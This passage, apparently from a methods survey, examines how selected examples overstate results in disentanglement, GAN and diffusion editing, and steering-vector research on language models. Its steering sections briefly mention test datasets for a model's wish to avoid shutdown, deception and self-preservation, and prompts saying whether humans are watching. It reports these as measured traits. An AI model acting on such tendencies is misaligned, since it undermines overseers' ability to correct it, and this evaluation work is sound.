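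If scores followed a normal distribution, discarding the lower half would raise the average by about 0.8 standard deviations and reduce the spread to about 60% of the original. The published score for β-VAE, 99.23% with a margin of 0.1, therefore describes its better results. Higgins and colleagues applied the same rule to the other trained models, which makes the comparison fairer, although the rule helps a method with erratic training more than a stable one. The ordinary autoencoder scored 61.58%, and the rule alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

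A more recent paper, Shi (2026), *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, involves a choice of configuration. Shi adds a training term that rewards each dimension for taking a wide variety of values. In the abstract, Shi reports that the best configuration cut reconstruction error by 38%, then adds that "this reduction is not uniform across configurations". In the list of contributions, Shi describes the same result as a reduction of "up to 38%". Like a figure with a single clean row, this wording presents only the best result. Shi gives much more informative ranges for two other results, including a 9 to 14% improvement in one disentanglement score.

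Starting points can also change a score directly. Ngo and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, on which lower is better. Their model, SemafoVAE, must be given the factors to generate, such as shape and colour. At first they reused one set of factors in every batch, and SemafoVAE scored more than 90 on the 3D shapes, sixth of nine models and worse than an ordinary autoencoder's 74.57. When they drew new factors for each batch, its score fell to 28.62, the best of the nine, although neither the model nor the metric had changed. The second procedure is more sensible, because the measure compares whole collections of images and repeated factors make a collection less varied.

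### Inspection as evidence and as a tool

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers who study the insides of neural networks often assume, without checking, that a method reflects something real about the model and that the individual examples they show represent the phenomenon they illustrate. A vivid picture can create a strong feeling of understanding even if neither assumption holds.

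They argue that looking at pictures is a weak test because it can't cover the number of models, inputs and settings needed for a reliable conclusion. It can also lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", of examples that exaggerate a property. An ambiguous picture can work like an inkblot test, in which researchers see what they already believed. The remedy they propose is to state a specific, falsifiable claim in advance and then test it by measurement.

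Leavitt and Morcos's main case study is the saliency map, a heat map meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. They recount a test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with fresh starting values, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People find edges meaningful, so maps that highlighted sensible things, such as a cat's ears, looked convincing whatever the model was doing.

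The first assumption is safer for traversals than for saliency maps, because each picture in a row is a real output of the generator and so can't be unrelated to the model in the way those maps were. Whether a traversal figure misleads therefore depends mostly on the second assumption. Leavitt and Morcos's argument establishes that unrepresentative examples are a risk, but they don't estimate how often authors choose such examples, and the case study on saliency concerns a different failure.

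Another of their examples does apply to anchors. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, almost every draw lies at about the same distance from the centre, like a point on a soap bubble. With 512 dimensions, that distance is about 22.6 and seldom varies by more than 2. The average code is at distance zero, so it is far from almost every code the generator receives at random. This makes the average face one of the least typical anchors for a traversal, though an author might choose it because it seems neutral.

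There is also a good case for showing examples, and Leavitt and Morcos accept much of it. They call intuition essential for building understanding, and they note that a method can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means. For example, by browsing, Härkönen and colleagues noticed that making a car sportier also put it on an open road, that turning a dog often opened its mouth, and that the most masculine faces tended to gain a microphone. A score for head angle or car type would not have detected these changes, and nobody would have known to measure them.

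Looking at the images can also reveal that a metric is misleading. Vemishetty and Arora compared image generators by the pixel-by-pixel error between their outputs and the original shapes. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the lowest error, but it often produced blank images. The originals were small white shapes on black, so a blank image got most of the pixels right, while a shape drawn too large got more of them wrong. Vemishetty and Arora advised readers not to treat the low error as evidence of better images.

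This defence applies to figures that illustrate a result or help researchers find one. It is weaker for figures used as evidence of how a model usually behaves. Higgins and colleagues conclude from comparing pictures that β-VAE tends to "consistently and robustly" discover more factors than its rivals. The many seeds in their appendix give that conclusion some support, but readers can't tell how much without a selection rule or a count of failures.

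## What tests with random starting points found in image models

Some researchers have tested directions from randomly drawn starting points, usually by asking people to judge the results. These tests show how often a direction passes when nobody picks the starting points, although few researchers count the clean results for each starting point.

### Learned directions against random ones

Voynov and Babenko applied their ten-code rating test to four generators. They learned 64 directions for handwritten digits (MNIST), 128 for anime faces, 200 for celebrity faces (CelebA) and 120 for BigGAN. The eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, passed a direction only if it acted consistently and changed one easily interpreted factor.

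They also tested random directions and the coordinate axes as controls, starting from the same codes. Each axis changes a single number in the code. The table gives the share of marks that were passes.

| Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

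On CelebA, learning the directions made almost no difference to the pass rate. At these rates, about 60 of the 200 learned directions would pass, compared with about 58 of 200 random ones. An author who wanted to print five good directions could easily find them in either set, so the figure would look equally good whether or not the learning had helped. The 0.01 gap in pass rate is also within the noise. Its standard error would be about 0.014 if each assessor marked 200 directions in each set and all the marks were independent.

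The same figure would be stronger evidence on MNIST, where about 30 of the 64 learned directions would pass but only about 4 of 64 random ones. A reader who sees only the pictures can't tell which of these two situations applies, because a figure of chosen directions includes no random ones for comparison.

The learned directions for CelebA may still have been more varied than the random ones. Voynov and Babenko trained a network to identify from a pair of images which direction had produced the change. It was right 90% of the time for the learned directions and 60% for the random ones. On BigGAN, the assessors also sorted the interpretable directions by type. Of the random ones, 84% changed the geometry, all by zooming. Of the learned ones, 45% changed the geometry, 35% the texture and 20% the colour. There is no such breakdown for CelebA, so we can't tell whether the random directions that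 passed there repeat one another.

These pass rates may be much lower than the directions' clean rates. If an assessor rejects a direction for a single bad row out of ten, a direction with a clean rate of 0.9 passes only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Voynov and Babenko let each assessor decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, so many of the directions that failed may have worked from most codes.

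The result also depends on how many directions the method learns. On BigGAN, the pass rate was 30% with 15 directions, 38% with 60, 75% with 90 and 69% with 120. Someone making a figure could choose from about 5 passing directions in the smallest set and about 83 in the largest. Voynov and Babenko note that larger sets often contain duplicates, so the 83 probably include some.

### Two later rating studies

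Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted this method to diffusion models by shifting the activations at the deepest point of the denoising network. Two of sixteen assessors marked each direction, using eight examples that were each a row of nine images. Every row had to change smoothly, and the change had to be consistent across all eight examples and easy to interpret. The average mark was 0.52 on handwritten digits, 0.36 on anime faces, 0.28 on celebrity faces and 0.31 on dogs.

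These rates look similar to Voynov and Babenko's, but the two tests differ in difficulty. If every example must be clean, a direction with a clean rate of 0.9 passes 43% of the time with eight examples and 35% with ten. Zhang and colleagues also used a small network to compute each shift from the image's own activations, rather than applying a fixed vector. This may have made the effects more consistent.

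The later study has no random control because its researchers expected random shifts to push images outside the range the model normally produces. Its score of 0.28 for celebrity faces is therefore hard to interpret, since random directions scored 0.29 on similar faces in the earlier study.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they drew the eight examples, but these probably started from random noise, like their other generated images. They deliberately trained more directions than they expected the data to contain, then included only the roughly disentangled ones in their figures. They write that their directions "can be generally applied to all samples". The figures support this claim better than the ratings do. On celebrity faces, 72% of the ratings were failures, though some of those directions may have been consistent but hard to interpret.

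Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, report using 100 random codes. Their method fits a chain of points through StyleGAN2's latent space and treats each link between neighbouring points as a possible direction. Twenty people compared it with GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR, another method that finds directions without labels. Each person received five codes and ranked the methods on seven edits by how convincingly they made the intended change while preserving the rest of the face. Their method clearly ranked first for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race, and was about level with GANSpace on rotation and with SeFa on gender.

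Vali and Bäckström searched for the directions, however, by looking at the faces along the chain and picking links that seemed to change the right attribute. They found the smile, hair colour, race and baldness directions on a chain of 4,096 points, which has 4,095 links. They then looked for the generator layers where each edit worked best. They did the same for SeFa, but took its directions from a pool of only 25. The random codes make this a fair test of the chosen directions, but it doesn't show how well a typical link would perform.

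Rankings also can't show whether the preferred direction changes only the intended attribute, but Vali and Bäckström's automatic scores help with this. They made rows of 41 images from 1,000 random codes and measured how strongly seven attributes changed along each row. They scaled the results so that each direction's seven scores added up to 1. The GANSpace direction for smiling scored 0.53 on age and only 0.005 on smile. Their own smile direction scored 0.40 on smile but also 0.31 on gender, so it was entangled even though the raters preferred it.

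### Rebuilding a target image

People can look at a traversal and wrongly feel that they understand a dimension. Ross, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* by comparing three models of the same simple data. One had five dimensions that exactly matched the known factors, one was a VAE, and one was an ordinary autoencoder that mixed the factors heavily.

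In the first task, participants saw traversals of one dimension from five random codes and could ask for more. They then judged whether that dimension was low, medium or high in a new example. Their accuracy did not clearly differ between the disentangled model and the entangled one. Their confidence and reported understanding were also nearly the same for all three models. Participants who thought aloud said they had matched the pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant.

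The second task was interactive reconstruction. The participant saw two examples generated from random codes, with a slider for every dimension of the first. The goal was to move the sliders until the first example matched the second, with at least 90% agreement. Participants could skip a question after 30 seconds of trying. This task separated the models clearly:

| Data | Matched to the true factors | VAE | Ordinary autoencoder |
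|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 75% solved | 51% | 15% |
| Wavy lines | 83% solved | 63% | 34% |

In this task, unlike in a traversal, the participant also moves the other dimensions, so each adjustment creates a new starting point for the next. If the effect of one slider depends on the position of another, the participant will soon encounter that dependence. The start and target are both random, and the task includes every dimension, so the author cannot leave out the bad ones.

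Ross and colleagues then applied the task to handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors. Participants solved 38% of the questions with an ordinary autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a version of β-TCVAE that also learned from the digit labels. Individual results had standard deviations of about 25 percentage points, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

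The digit study also had a selection effect. Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one of seven questions, partly to remove people who had given up. Among the ten-dimensional models, this kept 88% of participants who used the label-trained model and 42% of those who used the ordinary autoencoder. The published completion rates of 71% and 35% therefore leave out many people who couldn't solve any questions with the autoencoder, so the true gap is probably wider.

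A high completion rate doesn't prove that people understood every slider, because some participants ignored what the sliders meant and moved them one at a time while watching the agreement percentage rise. The rate also applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't measure any one direction separately. With hundreds of dimensions, the task would probably overwhelm people.

### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

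Many recent image editors apply a written instruction to a photograph, which serves as the anchor, and a slider sets the strength of the edit. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduced SlideBench, a set of 285 samples, five for each of 57 kinds of edit. AI judges compare neighbouring images along the slider and choose the one with the stronger edit, so a slider scores lower when its effect goes backwards. A second score measures how evenly the image changes, giving more weight to samples with a strong final edit so that a slider that does nothing cannot score well for being smooth. A third, for models with several sliders, measures whether moving one slider disturbs the attributes that the others control.

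*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on 300 image-instruction pairs. It found that existing sliders often have stretches where almost nothing changes, short stretches where the image changes abruptly, and places where the edit partly reverses. A figure with only four or five slider positions can miss all three problems. *UniSlider* also reports that earlier slider papers used small, non-public test sets.

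These benchmarks are much better evidence than a page of examples, because every method is tested on the same images. But people chose those images and instructions, and Serrano-Lozano and colleagues excluded edits with no meaningful halfway point, such as removing an object. The scores are also averages, so 0.9 for steady progress could mean that every slider takes one wrong step in ten, or that 90% of sliders are perfect and the rest never move forward.

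Neither benchmark measures how an edit varies with the random seed, though the seed can matter a great deal. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) found that equally large changes to the starting noise can change an image's meaning by very different amounts. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) ran each of 700 prompts with the same ten seeds to study inversion, the recovery of the starting noise behind an image so that the model can recreate it. Inversion usually worked for some prompts, usually failed for others, and depended on the seed for the rest. The experiment didn't test edits, but the same design would suit them because it can separate the effect of a difficult prompt from that of an unlucky seed.

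Work on directions inside diffusion models has used large samples and a range of strengths for other purposes. *SliderSpace* (2025) generated 2,500 images per concept, with three of 32 sliders switched on at random in each, to measure how varied the images were. That measurement doesn't show whether each slider changed only its own property.

*D-Scope* (2026) steered image generators with single features from sparse autoencoders. For each case, it reported the gain at whichever strength worked best. This makes the average gain look larger than a user would get at one fixed strength, and noise alone can make the best of several tries positive. Its better method for choosing features increased the intended change but didn't consistently preserve the rest of the image.

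*ELROND* (2026) shows failures, including cases where strong steering of one subject also changed another. Such examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. The FLUX.1 experiment described earlier, which used 600 seeds per level, comes closest to measuring how often steering changes only its target, but it too reported averages.

### How much depends on the training run

Random anchors show how one trained model behaves, but another training run may give a different result. To measure this variation, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covering six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The regularisation strength controls how strongly training encourages disentanglement, as β does in β-VAE.

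They used six disentanglement scores, all of which need to know the true factors behind the images:

- **The β-VAE score** comes from images that share one factor, such as size. A simple classifier must work out from their codes which factor they share.
- **The FactorVAE score** is a modified version that uses a majority vote.
- **The mutual information gap**, described earlier, compares the two most informative dimensions for a factor.
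- **SAP** makes a similar comparison using prediction errors.
- **DCI disentanglement** measures whether each dimension is important for predicting only one factor.
- **Modularity** measures whether each dimension carries information about only one factor.

All the scores except modularity tended to agree, though the strength of agreement varied between datasets.

On average, the method (the training objective) explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, so a good run with a poor setting could beat a bad run with a good one. Because the seed's share is slightly larger than the method's, a comparison based on one run of each method could easily reflect luck. If scores were normally distributed, the best of ten runs would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

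Traversals from a chosen model can mislead readers, depending on what the paper claims. They can fairly describe what users will get if that model is the one released. But if the paper claims that a training method usually produces clean dimensions, readers need to know about the other runs. Locatello and colleagues argue that reporting only a good setting and seed "amounts to showing the existence of a good model" and doesn't help anyone find one.

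Finding a good run is hard because the data alone cannot identify it. Suppose a code has two independent, normally distributed numbers, one for size and one for position. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers with exactly the same distribution. A model that uses the new numbers can produce the same pictures just as often, but each number now changes both size and position. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the model and data, no method can reliably learn disentangled dimensions from unlabelled examples.

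The study also tested ways to choose good models. Measures available without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. When settings that had scored best on one dataset were reused with a new seed on the same dataset and score, they did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was also different. Knowing a good setting also doesn't help an author choose which seed to keep.

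Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to rank runs without labels. They assume that disentangled runs resemble one another, while entangled runs mix the factors in different ways. Their method compares each run with others that have the same settings but different seeds:

1. It passes the same images through two models and records their codes.
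2. It measures how closely each dimension of one model matches each dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign.
3. It gives a high score when each useful dimension has one strong match and no others.
4. It repeats this for several pairs and takes the median as the run's score.

To score a pair of models, the method puts the similarities between their dimensions in a table. For each row and column, it squares the largest entry and divides by the sum of that row or column, then averages the results. Suppose both models have two useful dimensions. If each dimension matches exactly one in the other model, with a similarity of 1, the score is 1. If all four similarities are 0.5, each row and column gives 0.5² / 1, so the score is 0.25.

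Duan and colleagues tested 5,400 models. On the two datasets with full labels, their ranking, which uses no labels, had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings from scores that do. Comparing runs across all settings raised this to 0.60. The label-based rankings agreed with one another only slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.67.

The method can miss a single good run among many bad ones because no other run resembles it. It also tends to favour models that learn fewer factors. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If sporty cars usually appear on open roads in the data, every run might put both properties in the same dimension and still score well.

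Duan and colleagues partly checked their ranking by looking at traversals. In one example, β-TCVAE and β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751), but β-VAE scored clearly higher under the new method (0.607 against 0.444). They judged from the pictures that β-VAE was more disentangled. They may be right, but several of them had also developed β-VAE, and a visual check again requires choosing which examples to inspect.

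### What raters and automatic scores each miss

Directions that people find useless can still get high automatic scores. Voynov and Babenko's assessors passed none of the random directions for anime faces, yet the network identified those directions correctly 85% of the time. An entangled change can be easy to recognise if it is distinctive. Similarly, of Zhang and colleagues' four datasets, celebrity faces had the highest recognition accuracy, 93%, but the lowest human rating.

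Scores based on known factors can also miss cases where one dimension controls two properties. Suppose a dimension has four settings: no smile or glasses, a smile only, glasses only, and both. If no other dimension carries information about either property, the mutual information gap is at its maximum for both, even though moving along this dimension changes smiles and glasses together. Modularity would show this, because it measures how many factors each dimension carries.

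Vali and Bäckström had no detector for hair colour, so their scores don't measure whether their hair colour direction changed it. Among the attributes they did measure, the direction scored highest on smile, at 0.47, which is a side effect.

Human raters can notice changes that nobody planned to measure, but they see far fewer starting points, often too few to rule out fairly common failures. The layout of a figure can also confuse them. In Ross and colleagues' traversal task, participants struggled to follow a shape moving sideways because the row of pictures ran in the same direction, but they were almost always right about vertical movement.

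Raters can also disagree with a score because they consider things it doesn't measure. SeFa's smile direction had a slightly higher smile score than Vali and Bäckström's (0.46 against 0.40), but raters, who were told to value preserving the person's identity, preferred Vali and Bäckström's. That direction also preserved identity better when measured with a face-recognition network: for moderate edits, similarity to the original face was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for SeFa's.

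## How steering effects vary from prompt to prompt

In a steering table, the starting example is the prompt. The same vector can push a language model towards the intended behaviour on one prompt and away from it on another. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure this variation prompt by prompt, and later researchers have looked for its causes and ways to predict it.

### Measuring the effect on each prompt

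Tan and colleagues steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most datasets cover a single trait, such as narcissism, an interest in science or a wish to avoid being shut down. Each question has two answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. Positive steering should make the answer that shows the trait more likely, so that answer is the "wanted" one even if the trait is unattractive.

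A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For each question, the difference between the wanted answer's logit and the unwanted answer's was measured at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector. The prompt's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences. If the difference climbs steadily from −3 to 3 over this range, for example, the slope is 6/3 = 2. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, since more steering makes the wanted answer less likely relative to the unwanted one.

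The slopes varied widely on every dataset, and on several, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative. A vector with only small random effects would also produce a share of about half, so that share alone doesn't prove that steering has the opposite of its intended effect. But on some of the datasets that were hard to steer, such as one about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the slopes formed two separate clusters. Sometimes one cluster lay below zero, which suggests that the vector had real but opposite effects on two kinds of prompt.

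The layout of the question explained part of the variation in steering effects between prompts. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B marked the wanted answer, and on the yes/no datasets they had also balanced "Yes" and "No", but the vectors still worked better with some layouts than with others. Prompts were generally easier to steer when the wanted answer was "Yes", while the easier letter depended on the dataset. These two factors explained a large share of the variance on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

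The main figure shows 13 of the 40 datasets, which Tan and colleagues call a representative sample, and the appendix shows the rest, so readers can check that choice. The study's main limitation is that the model only has to pick a letter. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of test would make the results more useful in practice.

### How a rising average hides opposite effects

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and the wanted answer is B on 50 of them and A on the other 50. The vector makes the behaviour slightly more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to answer B. Each unit of steering adds 1 to the logit difference (wanted minus unwanted answer) through its effect on the behaviour. The bias towards B adds another 2 when the wanted answer is B and subtracts 2 when it is A. Without steering, the logit difference is −1 on every prompt, so the unwanted answer is always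 more likely.

| Steering strength | Logit difference, wanted answer B | Logit difference, wanted answer A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The average rises steadily, with a slope of 1, although half the prompts are anti-steerable. Balancing the letters only hides this problem, because it makes the letter effect cancel out in the average.

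A table of four prompts from the B group would show four clean switches from the unwanted answer to the wanted one. The author might select such prompts without noticing, for example by picking questions with the same layout to keep the table tidy. If the four prompts were drawn at random, all four would switch only about 6% of the time. On average, two would keep the unwanted answer, and a reader would probably conclude that steering had no effect on them, because a table of answers can't show that their logit difference fell from −1 to −2.

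Printed answers can also make an anti-steerable prompt look like a success. If the model already prefers the wanted answer and steering lowers the difference from 4 to 2, the model still prints the wanted answer. A table that lists only steered answers would then make it look as if steering had produced that answer.

The average can rise even when most prompts move the wrong way. If 40 prompts have a slope of 3 and 60 have a slope of −1, the average slope is 0.6.

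*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, reports a case from a dataset about gun rights in which the average rose smoothly with steering, but a significant fraction of the individual examples moved the opposite way. It also describes a similar problem with a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The feature was active in only one of the two sentence patterns tested, and averaging over both hid this. In general, if an intervention works on some examples and does nothing on the rest, the average effect is still positive.

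### Why some behaviours steer better than others

A vector might fail because the researchers wrote its training prompts badly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind and again Llama 2 7B. They built vectors from seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer. All test prompts had the same format, so the experiment measures the effect of the training prompts, not of how a user words a request.

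All seven types raised the average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of test prompts moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. If an author drew four prompts at random, all four would move the right way about 89% of the time in the 3% dataset and 6% of the time in the 50% dataset. If the author hand-picked the four prompts, they could look equally good in both.

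Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training data that could explain this variation. The steering vector is again the average difference in activations between wanted and unwanted answers. Datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. This makes sense because when the differences point in many directions, their average doesn't match many of them.

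They also measured how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. They projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculated the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected groups and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. They set the scale so that the averages lie at 1 and −1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2, and for normal distributions about 16% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 0.5, then d′ is 4 and only about 2% does. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

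Braun (2026) concludes in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it. Ambiguous questions, for instance, could both scatter the activations and make the answers harder to steer.

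Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the gap between positive and negative examples. This seems to contradict the result on separation, but they used the size of the gap, whereas d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group. A large gap may not help if the examples within each group are spread even more widely. Bas and Novak also scored free text on many kinds of behaviour, so the two studies differ in too many ways to show which measure better predicts steering success in general.

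Some prompts are also hard to steer because they leave little room for a different response. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers models from one software tool to another, such as from a calculator to a weather service. Models are hard to steer away from the calculator when the request is "Calculate 15 * 37". A vaguer request would probably be easier to redirect, so an author who prefers open-ended prompts for demonstrations may be choosing the easiest cases.

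### Free text, strength and coherence

In free text, steering can produce the intended behaviour and still ruin the answer. Bas and Novak measured both outcomes by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards each of their 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts per behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance. For comparison, they also told the model what to be, using "You are" followed by a description. The table gives the average trait scores for four of their five categories.

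| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They explain this by arguing that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but the ranking may depend on the settings. In their separate search over steering strengths, stock characters and style cues had the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower.

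The trait score usually rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while coherence and relevance only fell. Across all trials, average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. If these averages include very strong settings, they exaggerate how much steering at a well-chosen strength reduces coherence and relevance. All the scores are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether every answer became somewhat worse or some answers failed completely.

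A much smaller test in January 2025 used a more carefully chosen mix of prompts. It used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects sparse-autoencoder features from a written goal such as "be funny". The test covered ten goals, with 30 prompts each, on an 8B and a 70B Llama model. For each goal, 20 prompts covered general topics, five suited the goal, and five made the goal hard to follow. This mix matters because a demonstration could easily use only prompts that suit the goal.

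A week-long project tested one company's tool, using a model to score behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Adding the goal to the prompt instead left coherence intact and, in most cases, changed behaviour at least as well. Using both gave the strongest behaviour but still lowered coherence. In one failure, steering for creativity turned a story about a magical forest into a string of words that kept repeating "ideas". These numbers are only a rough guide because the project was short and covered a single tool, which has since changed.

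The largest set of results comes from Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, who generated 1.4 million steered answers. They combined 150 concepts with the same 50 prompts, three small models, two ways of making the vector, and either 45 or 18 strengths. A judging model sorted each answer into one of three groups:

- **Under-steered:** the concept is missing.
- **Successful:** the answer includes the concept and still addresses the prompt coherently.
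- **Over-steered:** the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently.

Success here is close to a clean effect, although the judge didn't check for other unintended changes. Fan and colleagues also removed cases in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. Keeping them would have made steering look more effective than it was. Three people checked 600 of the labels and largely agreed with them.

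Depending on the model and method, only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful. These rates average over every strength, including many too weak or too strong, so they underestimate what a user could achieve after tuning the strength. The useful range of strengths varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase took the model straight from too little steering to too much. Surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, had lower success rates than broader qualities, such as a persona or a topic.

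One steering strength won't suit every prompt, so Fan and colleagues also searched for a separate strength for each prompt. They counted a search as successful if any strength it tried worked. Such a search is useful to someone who can check the answers and discard the failures, but a table made this way would show each prompt at the best of up to 45 strengths.

The best steering strength may even change within an answer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that calculating a separate strength for each token worked better than existing steering methods. Ordinary prompting was still better on a benchmark of more complex instructions.

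### Sparse autoencoders outside the selected cases

Some of the best-known steering demonstrations use sparse autoencoders. In work published in January 2026, researchers tried to repeat Anthropic's main results with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They could extract recognisable features and steer with them, but the results were fragile and depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They concluded that the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often lacks the reliability needed for safety work.

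This replication can't establish how often sparse-autoencoder steering works in general, partly because better feature selection may help. *Steering LLMs?* reports that with several sets of improved feature labels, steering performed about as well as a reference model adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. The researchers developed the method on one layer of the model and kept a second layer out of the tuning, so their settings are less likely to work only where they were tuned. Poor feature labels and selection may therefore explain some of the earlier failures.

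### How far results carry over to other models

The choice of model can also make a method look better than it is. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that earlier papers had evaluated on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

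Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using a benchmark of questions that often lead people to false answers. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% on the oldest Llama model. One other model improved, five stayed the same, and three got worse, with the largest drop from 44% to 39%. These results use each model's best setting, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

They tested the other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both compress a few worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a vector that should let the model do the task without examples. Performance again varied greatly, and some families showed no improvement even after extensive tuning. This study compares models and tasks, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. All three of its methods also differ from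 the mean-difference steering that Tan and colleagues studied.

How well that kind of steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Results were similar when two more models were added. An author could therefore get good results on several models simply because the behaviour is easy to steer.

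### Behaviours that steer reliably

Some behaviours steer well on nearly every prompt. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested five behaviours on three more recent models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They chose the steering layer and strength on one set of questions and measured the result on another. In multiple-choice tests, steering raised the share of wanted answers in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

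The largest gain was for preferring a small immediate reward. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the share of wanted answers rose from 24% to 98%, or from 12 to 49 of the 50 test questions. In Tan and colleagues' study, a dataset about the same behaviour had shown two clusters of slopes, so a behaviour that is unreliable in one setup may be reliable in another. The newer study used different models and chose the layer separately for each behaviour, and either change could have helped. With only one failure in 50 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence.

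Hundia and colleagues also got good results in free text, where they rejected any setting that made more than a few answers incoherent. When they built the vectors by averaging over whole responses, steering usually raised the behaviour scores substantially. The clearest exception was a wish for self-preservation in Qwen 3.5 9B, where steering barely raised the score even at the best layer.

Steering can also work well for choosing tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that steering selected the right tool 71% to 99% of the time on eight models, provided the tool's name began differently from the others. When several names began with "get", accuracy fell to between 11% and 20%, because steering could produce the shared first word and then the wrong ending. A score based only on the first word would have missed these failures.

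Vectors can also keep working when the system prompt changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors under an ordinary system prompt, then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, for example by telling the model that humans were or were not watching it. Datasets where steering worked well under the ordinary prompt usually showed the same under the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

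Steering was somewhat weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. It also tended to transfer less well when the new instructions had greatly changed the model's unsteered behaviour, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do. The correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show whether the same prompts succeeded in both settings.

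### Which failures researchers can predict

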